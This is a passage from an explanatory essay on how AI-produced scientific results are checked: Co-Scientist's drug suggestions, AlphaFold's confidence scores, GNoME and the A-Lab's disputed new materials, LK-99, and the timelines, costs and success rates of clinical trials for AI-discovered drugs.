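The hit rates of three in five and one in three apply to drugs that both the system and the specialists had selected, so they are weak evidence about the other 25 suggestions. Many cancer drugs kill cells in a dish, so a comparison with five drugs chosen by specialists alone, or at random, would also help.

The hits are less impressive on closer inspection. KIRA6, the success among the new candidates, halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. Non-leukaemic control cells needed 180 nanomolar, which suggests that some dose might harm the cancer and spare healthy cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, far more than the control cells. Binimetinib, one of the first three hits, worked at very low doses in most of the leukaemia lines, but it had already shown limited benefit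 in a trial of heavily treated patients. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease, a different hypothesis that needs its own trial.

Checking the antibiotic resistance case needed no new laboratory work, because José Penadés's group already had the answer. A test like this is a good way to find out whether a system can reach a true explanation from the published literature, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it will. Testing the system on a hundred unpublished results from different laboratories would give a usable estimate.

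Any such estimate also requires a record of failures. Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry in which researchers would log every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it. Without one, outsiders see only the successes that laboratories choose to publish and cannot tell whether they came from ten attempts or a thousand.

### Predicted protein structures

Biologists use AI predictions of protein structures on a huge scale without testing each one. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape helps determine what a protein does. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years, while Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence, often within minutes. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures. The Protein Data Bank, the main archive of structures determined by experiment, holds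 about a quarter of a million. That is around 800 predictions for every experimental structure, and the real gap is wider because the archive contains many structures of the same proteins.

People can use these predictions because AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. It scores each amino acid from 0 to 100 for how closely the predicted shape around it should match an experimental one. Google DeepMind says researchers value AlphaFold partly for this, since they know when to trust a prediction and when to use another method. A biologist might rely on the high-scoring core of a protein, ignore a loose end with a score of 40, and experiment only on a low-scoring region whose shape matters.

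This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often or how closely the predictions turn out to be right. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so researchers can check it by testing a sample. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gives each a 90% chance of being correct. If researchers test 100 of them at random, for a tenth of the cost of testing them all, and about 90 hold up, they can expect roughly 90% of the other 900 to be correct, give or take six percentage points.

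A regular contest called CASP has provided such a check for protein structure prediction since 1994. Teams predict the shapes of proteins whose experimental structures are not yet public, and the organisers compare the predictions with those structures. The design is the same as in the antibiotic resistance test, but with many proteins instead of one question.

In the example, about 100 of the 1,000 predictions are wrong, and calibration does not identify which ones. That may be acceptable to someone surveying thousands of proteins, but a company about to spend years developing a drug to fit one pocket of one protein has good reason to determine the protein's structure by experiment.

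The scores can also mislead when a protein differs from those used to test them. A single mutation can stop a protein from folding properly, yet AlphaFold may still predict nearly the normal shape. A high score also applies only to the local shape. It does not show whether a drug will bind or how two distant parts of the protein sit relative to each other, though AlphaFold gives a separate estimate of their relative position.

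Protein designers generate new sequences by computer, score them with a structure predictor, and make only the most promising ones in the laboratory. Choosing the best few of 10,000 designs favours those that the predictor has overrated, so the scores of the chosen designs are likely to be too high on average. Laboratory tests show which designs actually work, and the share that do varies widely. BindCraft is a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. Its developers reported in 2025 that between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target.

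Google DeepMind describes calibrated confidence for open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem. AlphaFold's developers could train and test their confidence scores against a large archive of experimental results. No comparable archive exists for hypotheses about fibrosis or leukaemia, and building one would mean recording failed experiments, which biologists rarely publish.

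## New materials

Materials scientists can learn from a large archive of experimental results, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which holds more than 200,000 crystal structures. AI systems trained on data derived from it have proposed far more crystals than it contains. Someone who announces a new material may be making any of four claims, and each needs a different check.

| Claim | Check | Time | What can still go wrong |
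|---|---|---|---|
| The crystal should be stable | Calculation of its energy | Hours | A wrong energy or an overlooked competitor |
| Someone can make it | Synthesis | Minutes to months | Another recipe might have worked |
| The sample is that crystal | X-ray diffraction and expert analysis | Minutes to hours for the scan, often longer for the analysis | Different crystals can give nearly the same pattern |
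| It has a useful property | Measurement, then tests in a device | Minutes to years | An impurity may cause the effect |

Synthesis times vary most. Some alloys form within minutes when an electric arc melts the ingredients together. But Bisht and colleagues note that an attempt can take months, and that someone must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

### Calculating stability

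A crystal is stable if rearranging its atoms into other compounds would not lower their energy. Researchers usually estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a crystal's energy from how its electrons are spread through space. They then compare the crystal's energy with that of the lowest-energy mixture of competing compounds that contains the same atoms.

Suppose that elements A and B are assigned zero energy and that their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. To be stable, a proposed compound A₃B must have a lower energy than a mixture of AB and leftover A. Half the atoms in that mixture belong to AB, so its energy is −200 meV per atom. If DFT gives −230 meV per atom for A₃B, the compound is 30 meV per atom lower than the mixture and should be stable. Plotting the lowest achievable energy for every proportion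 of A and B gives a line called the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it.

Whether a compound counts as stable depends on which competitors people have thought of. If someone later finds a compound A₂B with an energy of −330, a mixture of A₂B and A has an energy of about −248, and A₃B drops off the list of stable compounds although its own energy hasn't changed.

Google DeepMind used this test in GNoME, the largest search of its time, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). GNoME generated candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated their energies, DFT calculated the energies of the promising ones, and the network then trained on the results. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidate structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

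GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with each other, 381,000 remained on the updated hull, and at least 5,000 older entries were no longer on it. Merchant and colleagues repeated the calculation with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals still came out as stable.

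Experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that GNoME can find real crystals. These are 0.2% of the 381,000 predictions, but that is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Nobody appears to have published a running total since then, though even a thousand more would leave over 99% of the list untested. In a presentation in October 2024, Google DeepMind still gave the figure of 736, along with some new chlorides that another group had made using GNoME's energies. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME with the ICSD and listed 17 structures that experimenters had recently made.

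Google DeepMind described GNoME's list of predicted materials as an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity, and some chemists objected. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, count a material as discovered only when someone has made it, and call predicted materials "candidates". According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were novel, credible and useful all at once. The Stack quotes their complaint that many of the candidates have crystal structures already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD).

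However, *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 of the candidates that Google DeepMind had released and found that only 3.6% used a set of elements that appears in any ICSD formula since 1980. If these 5,000 are typical of the whole list, which they may not be, GNoME mostly fills familiar arrangements of atoms with combinations of elements that chemists have hardly tried.

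### Why a stable compound may not form

Like the results of any simulation, DFT results need experimental tests. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc three to five times, for up to 30 seconds each time, then kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

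Only eight of the 34 formed the predicted structure or a close alternative with the same composition, and chemists had already reported three of those eight. Of the other five, three were new compounds by the strictest standard and two were borderline. One of the borderline compounds was YCoSi₃; a 1974 paper gave its composition but not its structure.

Eleven of the failures separated into several other compounds, mostly known ones. This can happen when the calculation leaves out a competing compound or gets an energy wrong. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. DFT can also miss compounds that chemists make routinely. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Materials Project database has 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of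 the hull, but that the common mineral cristobalite is not among them.

Another ten samples probably had the right overall framework but the wrong arrangement of atoms. In an ordered crystal, each kind of site holds one element. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements occupy the same kind of site at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed salt. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) count 47% of ICSD entries as disordered in this or a related way. The large databases of predicted crystals contain only ordered ones, because a calculation for a disordered crystal has to cover many possible arrangements.

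Those databases also give energies at absolute zero, but materials are made in hot furnaces. At a temperature T, the stable form is the one with the lowest free energy, E − TS, where the entropy S grows with the number of ways to arrange the atoms. When two elements share sites equally and completely at random, TS is kT ln 2 per site (k is Boltzmann's constant), or about 76 meV at 1,000 °C. If half of the crystal's atoms sit on such sites, disorder lowers the free energy by 38 meV per atom. The ordered crystal is therefore stable only if its energy is lower than the disordered crystal's by more than that. A sample that cools quickly can keep the disorder at room temperature.

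GNoME's crystals may be especially prone to this because many contain several metals, and metals with similar chemistry swap places easily. *Bridging Theory and Experiment* reports that 81% of the four-element GNoME crystals that the paper's own model classified as possible to make contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that people have made.

Some of these failures can be predicted with little effort. Jakob and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance of disorder from a compound's formula alone. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 of their 34 targets had a low estimated chance of disorder, lay below the hull in one database, and passed a simulated test of whether vibrations would destroy the structure. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. If the team had tried only those 11, it would have needed fewer than 1.5 attempts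 per success instead of more than 4. But the team found this pattern in the same 34 results, so choosing targets this way will probably work less well on new ones.

Success also varies greatly with the target. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family, and another that tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Records of such failures are useful. Bisht and colleagues describe a model that was trained on unpublished failed syntheses and chose conditions for making new vanadium compounds better than experienced chemists did.

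### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On the day Google DeepMind published GNoME, a group in Berkeley reported that in 17 days a robot laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). Robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind up the product and take an X-ray pattern. Machine-learning models then identify what is in the product. If the target makes up half of it or less, the system tries another recipe. About 30% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tested produced their targets.

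This process depends on reading the X-ray pattern correctly. Regularly spaced layers of atoms scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles, so a powdered crystal produces a series of peaks. To identify a sample, researchers calculate the pattern a suspected crystal would produce and adjust the details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A good fit does not prove that the sample contains that crystal, because other crystals, or mixtures of them, may fit just as well.

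Leeman, Liu and colleagues recovered the A-Lab's data from its published graphs and repeated the analysis (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024). They concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Of the samples the A-Lab group had classed as full successes, all but one had at least one serious problem. Half had a very poor fit, sometimes with strong peaks unexplained. For two thirds, the predicted crystal was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and nothing in the data showed that the atoms were ordered. Three were compounds already in the ICSD.

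One example is Mg₃NiO₄, which formed only after people reground and reheated the sample. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites, which would produce an additional peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also points to a random mixture, a kind of material chemists have studied for many years. The repeating unit measures 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, so it should measure about 4.203 in a random three-to-one mixture. In the A-Lab's sample, it measured 4.203.

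Five other products were probably lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. In three of the five, the elements that might be arranged in an ordered pattern scatter X-rays so similarly that the A-Lab's method could hardly have detected the pattern.

The A-Lab group responded formally in a 2026 *Author Correction*. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty, and said they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". Their manual reanalysis of the patterns, which reviewers assessed, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The group also removed one compound from the discussion because it had been included in the training data by mistake, which made the count 36 of 57. They dropped the word "novel" from the original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the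 accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

The correction by Szymanski and colleagues and the critique by Leeman and colleagues still differ on how well the data support some of the identifications, but much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues regard that version as a different material, and usually one that was already known. The critics have largely won on the claim that made the A-Lab famous, since the correction no longer describes the compounds as new to science. The claim that the laboratory can choose recipes, run them and usually obtain something with the intended composition has held up much better.

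The A-Lab's robots finished in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues submitted their reanalysis about two months after the paper appeared, and the correction took more than two years. Automation had sped up the mixing, heating and measuring, and the hard part became identifying what was in the crucible. At the A-Lab's pace, one laboratory would need about 310 years to try each of GNoME's 381,000 crystals once. Public funding could pay for hundreds of such laboratories, but few specialists can settle a disputed X-ray pattern, and the laboratories would produce patterns far faster than those specialists could examine them.

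Software can help with part of the problem. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* describes a geometric search that took a few seconds to find close matches in the ICSD for all 43 compounds the A-Lab group had reported, including partial successes and those made with human help. A close match may still differ in an important way, such as having gallium where the new crystal has indium. The search therefore gives an expert a short list of known crystals that could be ruled out before a laboratory announces a new material.

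### Later results from AI and automated laboratories

The same difficulty arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystals with requested properties. Its developers made one of the proposed crystals, TaCr₂O₆, in a disordered form and presented it as new. Juelsholt (2026) showed in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the sample closely matches a tantalum chromium oxide that chemists reported in 1971, and that this compound was in MatterGen's reference data.

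Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray pattern and found that tantalum made up about 43% of the metal atoms, not the intended 33%. The fit by MatterGen's developers had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt's figure may also be inaccurate because the developers did not describe their instrument, so Juelsholt recommends measuring the sample again. The developers wanted a very hard material, but they measured a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 169 gigapascals, which is lower than the known compound's 181.

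Prein and colleagues tried to choose better targets for an automated laboratory. They trained a model to estimate whether a crystal can be made and applied it to 4.4 million predicted structures. Further filters and expert judgement reduced these to 80, of which the laboratory attempted 24 over three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed. Seven of the other 16 contained their target.

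Seven out of 16 is a good rate for crystals picked from millions, but chemists had already reported six of the seven, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues. The seventh appears to be a new form of Y₂MnFeO₆, which made up only 3.3% of its sample. Prein and colleagues targeted known crystals partly because they relied on the Materials Project's labels to tell known crystals from theoretical ones, and some labels were wrong. Selecting the targets most likely to form also favours crystals that closely resemble known ones. Experts made the final identifications, so the process was less autonomous than the A-Lab's.

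Automated laboratories have an easier task when they aim to improve a known type of material. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes Rainbow, a laboratory with four robotic modules that ran 3,648 syntheses of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that emit light. It searched for recipes whose crystals gave bright light of a pure colour at six chosen energies. The robots could measure the light from each batch directly, so the search did not depend on proving that a crystal was new. A manufacturer would still need to know how long the crystals last, which takes much longer to test.

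### LK-99

A claim from July 2023 was checked much faster. A South Korean team announced that LK-99, a lead phosphate with copper in place of some of the lead, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and all the established ones need extreme cold or enormous pressure. The team's evidence included a sharp drop in resistance at about 104 °C and a sample that partly floated above a magnet.

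The recipe for LK-99 needed common ingredients and a few days in an ordinary furnace. Laboratories around the world tried it at once, often posting their results within days. Their samples, like the original, contained copper sulfide as an impurity. Copper sulfide changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C, and a group in Beijing showed that its resistance falls sharply at that temperature even without LK-99. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then grew crystals of LK-99 without the impurity and found that they were transparent and hardly conducted electricity. By the middle of August, less than four weeks after the announcement, most specialists had concluded that LK-99 was not a superconductor.

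With LK-99, too, researchers did not know what was in the sample. The purified crystals and the measurement on copper sulfide settled the question in a way that more failed replications would not have, because they explained the original evidence.

Interest in room-temperature superconductors does not guarantee that a claim will be checked quickly. In October 2020 a group in the United States reported one that worked only at more than two million times atmospheric pressure. Few laboratories could reach that pressure, let alone repeat the work, and *Nature* did not retract the paper until September 2022. By contrast, many of GNoME's crystals could be made and checked with only a furnace and an X-ray machine, but hardly anyone has a reason to make a particular crystal until someone has a use for it.

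## Clinical trials

In the United States, no company may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, even if the drug might treat a fatal disease and patients are waiting for it. Since 1962, approval has required evidence that the drug is both safe and effective. Success in cells and mice only allows a company to begin clinical trials, which usually last most of a decade. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter these trials never win approval.

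### Three phases and a review

Phase 1 mainly tests safety. Doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and raise the dose to learn how much the body tolerates. In Phase 2, patients with the disease take the drug and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company then sends its results to the FDA for review.

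*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, estimated averages for each stage. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports lower success rates for 2014 to 2023. The last column of the table uses those lower rates for the same 100 drugs.

| Stage | People per trial | Months | Share that moves on | Left of 100 | Left of 100 at 2014–2023 rates |
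|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 51 | 28 | 60.2% | 60.2 | 47.0 |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 34 | 35.9% | 21.6 | 13.2 |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 38 | 65.5% | 14.2 | 7.2 |
| FDA review | none | 16 | 88.3% | 12.5 | 6.7 |

So roughly one drug in eight to one in fifteen gets through, and Phase 2 is the hardest step in both sets of figures. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the longer version of Norstella's analysis, puts the success rate at 19.1% for blood disorders and 4.5% for respiratory disease.

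The FDA's patient guide *Step 3* says that only 25% to 30% of drugs move on from Phase 3. The figure probably comes from an older FDA table, where it was the share of all drugs entering trials, not just those reaching Phase 3, that got through Phase 3.

Success rates can fall for good reasons. According to Norstella, the share of drugs that pass Phase 1 has dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%, partly because companies now look for early signs of an effect and stop work on drugs that show none. Stopping early means they don't enroll patients in, or spend money on, Phase 2 trials that would have failed.

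Phase 3 trials are large because useful effects are often small. If a drug cuts the share of patients who have a heart attack within a year from 10% to 8%, a trial needs about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some drugs have much bigger effects. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of psoriasis patients who took a new pill called zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 12% on placebo. A dozen patients in each group would probably have been enough to show that the pill works, but not to learn much about its safety. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, researchers have to give the drug to about 3,000 people.

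In its guide, the FDA also asks for two large controlled trials, although US law has allowed approval based on one trial plus supporting evidence since 1997. The second trial replicates the first. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both. Few other checks in science have as high a κ (decisiveness) as two good Phase 3 trials, at least for the patients and period they cover.

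### Waiting for outcomes, patients and paperwork

The stages in the table add up to 116 months, or nearly ten years. Companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished, and Sertkaya and Berger's figures for this overlap reduce the total to about seven years. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, finds less overlap and more delay. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, puts the time from first trial to approval at 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025.

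Only part of this time is latency, which money cannot shorten. Rentosertib, a pill for a scarring disease of the lungs, entered Phase 3 in September 2026. According to the tracker, about 320 patients will each take the pill or a placebo for a year, and the main results should arrive in October 2029. The year of treatment is latency, but most of the other 25 months will be spent finding patients at 47 Chinese medical centres, which need to enrol about seven each. An asthma antibody called GB-0895 has a similar timetable. Its first Phase 3 patient received a dose in January 2026, enrolment should finish in the first half of 2028, and results should follow within about a year.

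Recruitment took an average of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 months in 2024, according to an IQVIA executive. Recruiting at more hospitals could speed it up, as long as they did not compete for the same patients.

Administration takes up much of the remaining time. Before a trial starts, ethics committees must approve it and each hospital must sign a contract. Between trials, a company analyses its results, decides whether to go on and often has to raise money. The IQVIA Institute's *Reports and Publications* lists a three-month increase in these gaps among its main findings for 2026. The FDA's review adds 16 months on average, including the time companies take to answer the agency's questions.

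### The price of an approved drug

Sertkaya and Berger estimate that a company spends $132 million, in 2018 dollars, on a drug that succeeds at every stage. Most drugs fail, and sales of the successful ones have to cover the cost of the failures. Dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage reaches the market, and adding the results, gives about $450 million per approved drug.

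They then add the cost of capital, because money that a company spends on a Phase 1 trial could have earned a return elsewhere. They assume a return of 11% a year, so a dollar spent seven years before approval counts as about two dollars. This brings the figure to $845 million, and including studies after approval raises it to $879 million.

Other estimates are much higher. The best-known, by DiMasi and colleagues in 2016, is $2.6 billion, and ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites one of $4.04 billion that includes research on new uses for drugs already on sale. Outsiders can't check the data that anonymous companies volunteered to DiMasi and colleagues. Some critics also object to counting forgone returns, arguing that research is an ordinary expense for a drug company. The lower estimate leaves out manufacturing development, and its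 allowance for preclinical work relies on a ratio from the same confidential data.

The cost of developing a new drug, whatever the exact figure, rose for decades. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the inflation-adjusted cost of each approved drug had doubled about every nine years. They called this pattern Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the reverse of the steady progress in computer chips. According to OpenAI, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950.

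Rising failure rates explain only a little of the increase in cost per approved drug. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed six decades of studies and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs failed in clinical trials, with failure rates peaking in the 2000s and 2010s. Several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing, which matters more for their conclusions about mice than for the failure rates. A drop in success from 20% to 9% would by itself make each approval a little over twice as expensive. Eroom's law implies a 32-fold rise over the same 45 years or so, so most of the increase came from spending more on each attempt.

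New drugs have to compete with better existing treatments than earlier drugs did, as Tomašev and colleagues note. Halving a new drug's advantage over the best existing treatment quadruples the number of patients a trial needs to detect it.

The trend seems to have broken around 2010. In 2020, Scannell and other researchers reported that the long decline in productivity had stopped and partly reversed. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about twice the yearly average of the 2000s. If costs had kept doubling every nine years, they would have almost tripled between 2012 and 2026. But the recovery looks fragile. The success rates Norstella reports are at their lowest yet, and Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* shows that the number of drugs in development doubled while approvals stayed near 50 a year. Formation Bio makes its money by running trials more efficiently, so it has a reason to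 stress this gap.

### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

In November 2026 the tracker listed no drug discovered or designed with AI that had full FDA approval. Three were close enough to matter.

| Drug | Condition | Stage | Results so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71%, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision, early 2027 |
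| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Phase 3 | In Phase 2, lung capacity rose 98 ml on the top dose and fell 20 ml on placebo | Main results, October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3 | None yet from Phase 3 | Main results, late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib's place in the table is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with a combination of physics-based simulation and machine learning. The protein it blocks was already a known target. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. His objection is reasonable, because if any use of machine learning is enough, the label will soon cover nearly every new drug and will no longer be informative. Rentosertib is a much clearer case, since generative AI proposed both its target and its molecule. But its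 Phase 2 trial lasted 12 weeks and had 71 patients, only about 18 of them on the top dose, so the Phase 3 result could easily be different.

Another borderline case, a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck, has already succeeded in Phase 3. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that AI selects the treatment's targets in each patient's own tumour and that, combined with an existing drug, it met its goals for delaying the cancer's return. They regard this use of AI as making decisions about individual patients rather than discovering a drug.

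There have also been failures. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The company Recursion has stopped work on at least two drugs, according to *When Innovation Becomes Narrative*.

Success rates for AI-enabled drugs so far differ sharply by phase. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of these drugs at small companies passed Phase 1 over the latest three years, a much higher rate than for comparable drugs. In Phase 2 they did no better than comparable drugs, and too few had finished Phase 3 to compare. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis with the same pattern, in which 80% to 90% passed Phase 1 and about 40% passed Phase 2.

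Both samples are small. Four successes in ten trials would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The Phase 1 advantage may also come partly from the choice of targets. Roland notes that most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a protein that researchers already understood, and such drugs are more predictable. The pattern still makes sense, because AI can learn from plentiful data what makes a molecule safe and easy to absorb, but a better molecule will not help patients if blocking the protein it targets does not treat their disease.

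Andreas Bender, David Shaywitz, Jack Scannell and others make the same argument in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (*Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, 2026), and call AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz explains in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that they modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage and found that clinical success, especially around Phase 2, mattered most. Yet most AI work is on a much earlier step, finding molecules that bind to a target, because that is where the data are.

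Sertkaya and Berger's figures give a similar ranking. Raising the Phase 2 success rate by ten percentage points would cut about $65 million from the $450 million cost per approved drug. The same increase in the Phase 3 success rate would save $60 million, and in the Phase 1 rate $28 million. Halving the cost of all preclinical work would save about $70 million, but just as many drugs would fail in patients.

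### More candidates for the same volunteers

Each drug goes through an average of 1.7 Phase 1 trials, 1.5 Phase 2 trials and 2.7 Phase 3 trials. At the success rates in Sertkaya and Berger's report, 100 candidates therefore need about 66,000 volunteers, or 5,300 for every drug approved. Ten times as many candidates would need 660,000. Investors can supply more money fairly quickly, but they can't increase the number of people who have a given disease.

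Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who backs young biotechnology companies, argued in an October 2026 essay, summarised by Pearlman, that AI is about to make this shortage worse. AI lets small teams design molecules that once took a large company, but the models work best near what chemists already know, so the new candidates tend to aim at the same popular targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the top eight. They will compete for toxicology laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and many will end up no better than existing drugs. Booth expects this to get worse for three to five years before it improves.

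Booth writes as an investor and worries mainly about poor returns. Booth accepts that patients could still gain if the best of 100 similar drugs is better than the best of five. Booth also believes in AI for biology, so the warning is not a rival's complaint. The essay is weaker where it links the crowding of drug targets to AI. *Uneven Frontiers*, from a16z, another venture capital firm, says that the typical number of drugs per target rose from two or three to seven or eight over the past two decades. Much of that rise came before AI could design a useful molecule, and Pearlman says such crowding is as old as the modern drug industry.

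Crowding also fills the backlog with drugs that act on the same targets. If 100 drugs against one target each had an average Phase 2 trial, they would use 23,500 patients. The first few trials would show whether hitting the target helps, and most of the others would compare one molecule with another. Testing the hundredth drug would add much less knowledge than testing a new idea, but it would take just as many patients away from other studies.

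Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to produce narrowly targeted treatments, which would also strain recruitment because fewer patients would be eligible for each trial. Recruitment problems already delay trials or end them early. If 1% of 20,000 patients carry a mutation, only 200 could join a trial of a treatment that targets it, and many of them will live far from a participating hospital or will decline. Tomašev and colleagues add that trials already struggle to recruit enough people from under-represented groups, and that running more trials would make this harder.

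However, narrow targeting can make recruitment easier if the drug works much better in the chosen group. Suppose a drug helps only one patient in five. In a trial of all patients, the average effect is a fifth as large as in those it helps, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people. If a test could identify the patients who respond, the trial would need one twenty-fifth as many volunteers, drawn from a pool one-fifth the size. Recruitment would be five times easier, apart from the effort of testing people. Fragmentation is harmful when the narrower group responds no more strongly than everyone else, or when it is too small to reveal a dangerous side effect.

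### Better candidates and cheaper trials

The shortage might not last if fewer drugs failed, and there is good evidence that companies can choose better drug targets. Daphne Koller, who runs an AI drug company, collects some of it in *Sources & Evidence*. Drugs are about twice as likely to succeed, or 2.6 times as likely in newer data, if people with a natural variant in the target's gene have a different risk of the disease. AstraZeneca reported that after it began demanding stronger evidence for its targets, the share of its drug candidates that completed Phase 3 successfully rose from 4% to 19%.

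Better drug candidates would increase the demand for trial volunteers unless companies brought fewer drugs into trials. If the Phase 2 success rate doubled, 100 candidates would yield 25 approved drugs instead of 12.5, but twice as many would enter Phase 3, where the trials are largest. The number of volunteers needed would rise from about 66,000 to 103,000. Each approved drug would require 23% fewer volunteers, so patients would get more from every trial.

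Cheaper and simpler trials would help more directly. Sertkaya and Berger asked a panel of experts how much various reforms would save. Their estimates imply that the cost per drug would fall by 27% with a more efficient FDA review process, 23% with adaptive designs, which let researchers drop a failing dose or change a trial's size midway, and 22% with simpler protocols. Even if all three savings compounded, which is optimistic, the total would be 56%. That would undo about eleven years of Eroom's law but would be far too little to pay for ten times as many trials. The estimates are also opinions that nobody has tested on a whole industry.

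Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patient in March 2020. In June it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. That comparison included more than 6,000 patients. Doctors filled in short forms during ordinary hospital care, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. A trial with such a quick outcome could have taken two years under the usual arrangements, so most of the usual delay must have been avoidable.

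Hospitals were full of eligible patients, and a national emergency pushed other work aside. Few diseases offer those conditions. The same efficiency might cut rentosertib's 37 months to 15 or 18, but not to less than the year of treatment. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia would take many years to produce outcomes, however well it was run.

### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

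Researchers can shorten even this wait by measuring a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner than the outcome patients care about and stands in for it. For example, a trial may measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer. This may give an answer in months when measuring survival would take years, but the answer is less decisive because the surrogate may improve while the patient does not.

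A drug can improve a surrogate measure and still increase deaths, as a trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s showed. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning of sudden death, and doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide because they suppressed these heartbeats well. When researchers finally compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, more than double the rate on placebo (26 of 743).

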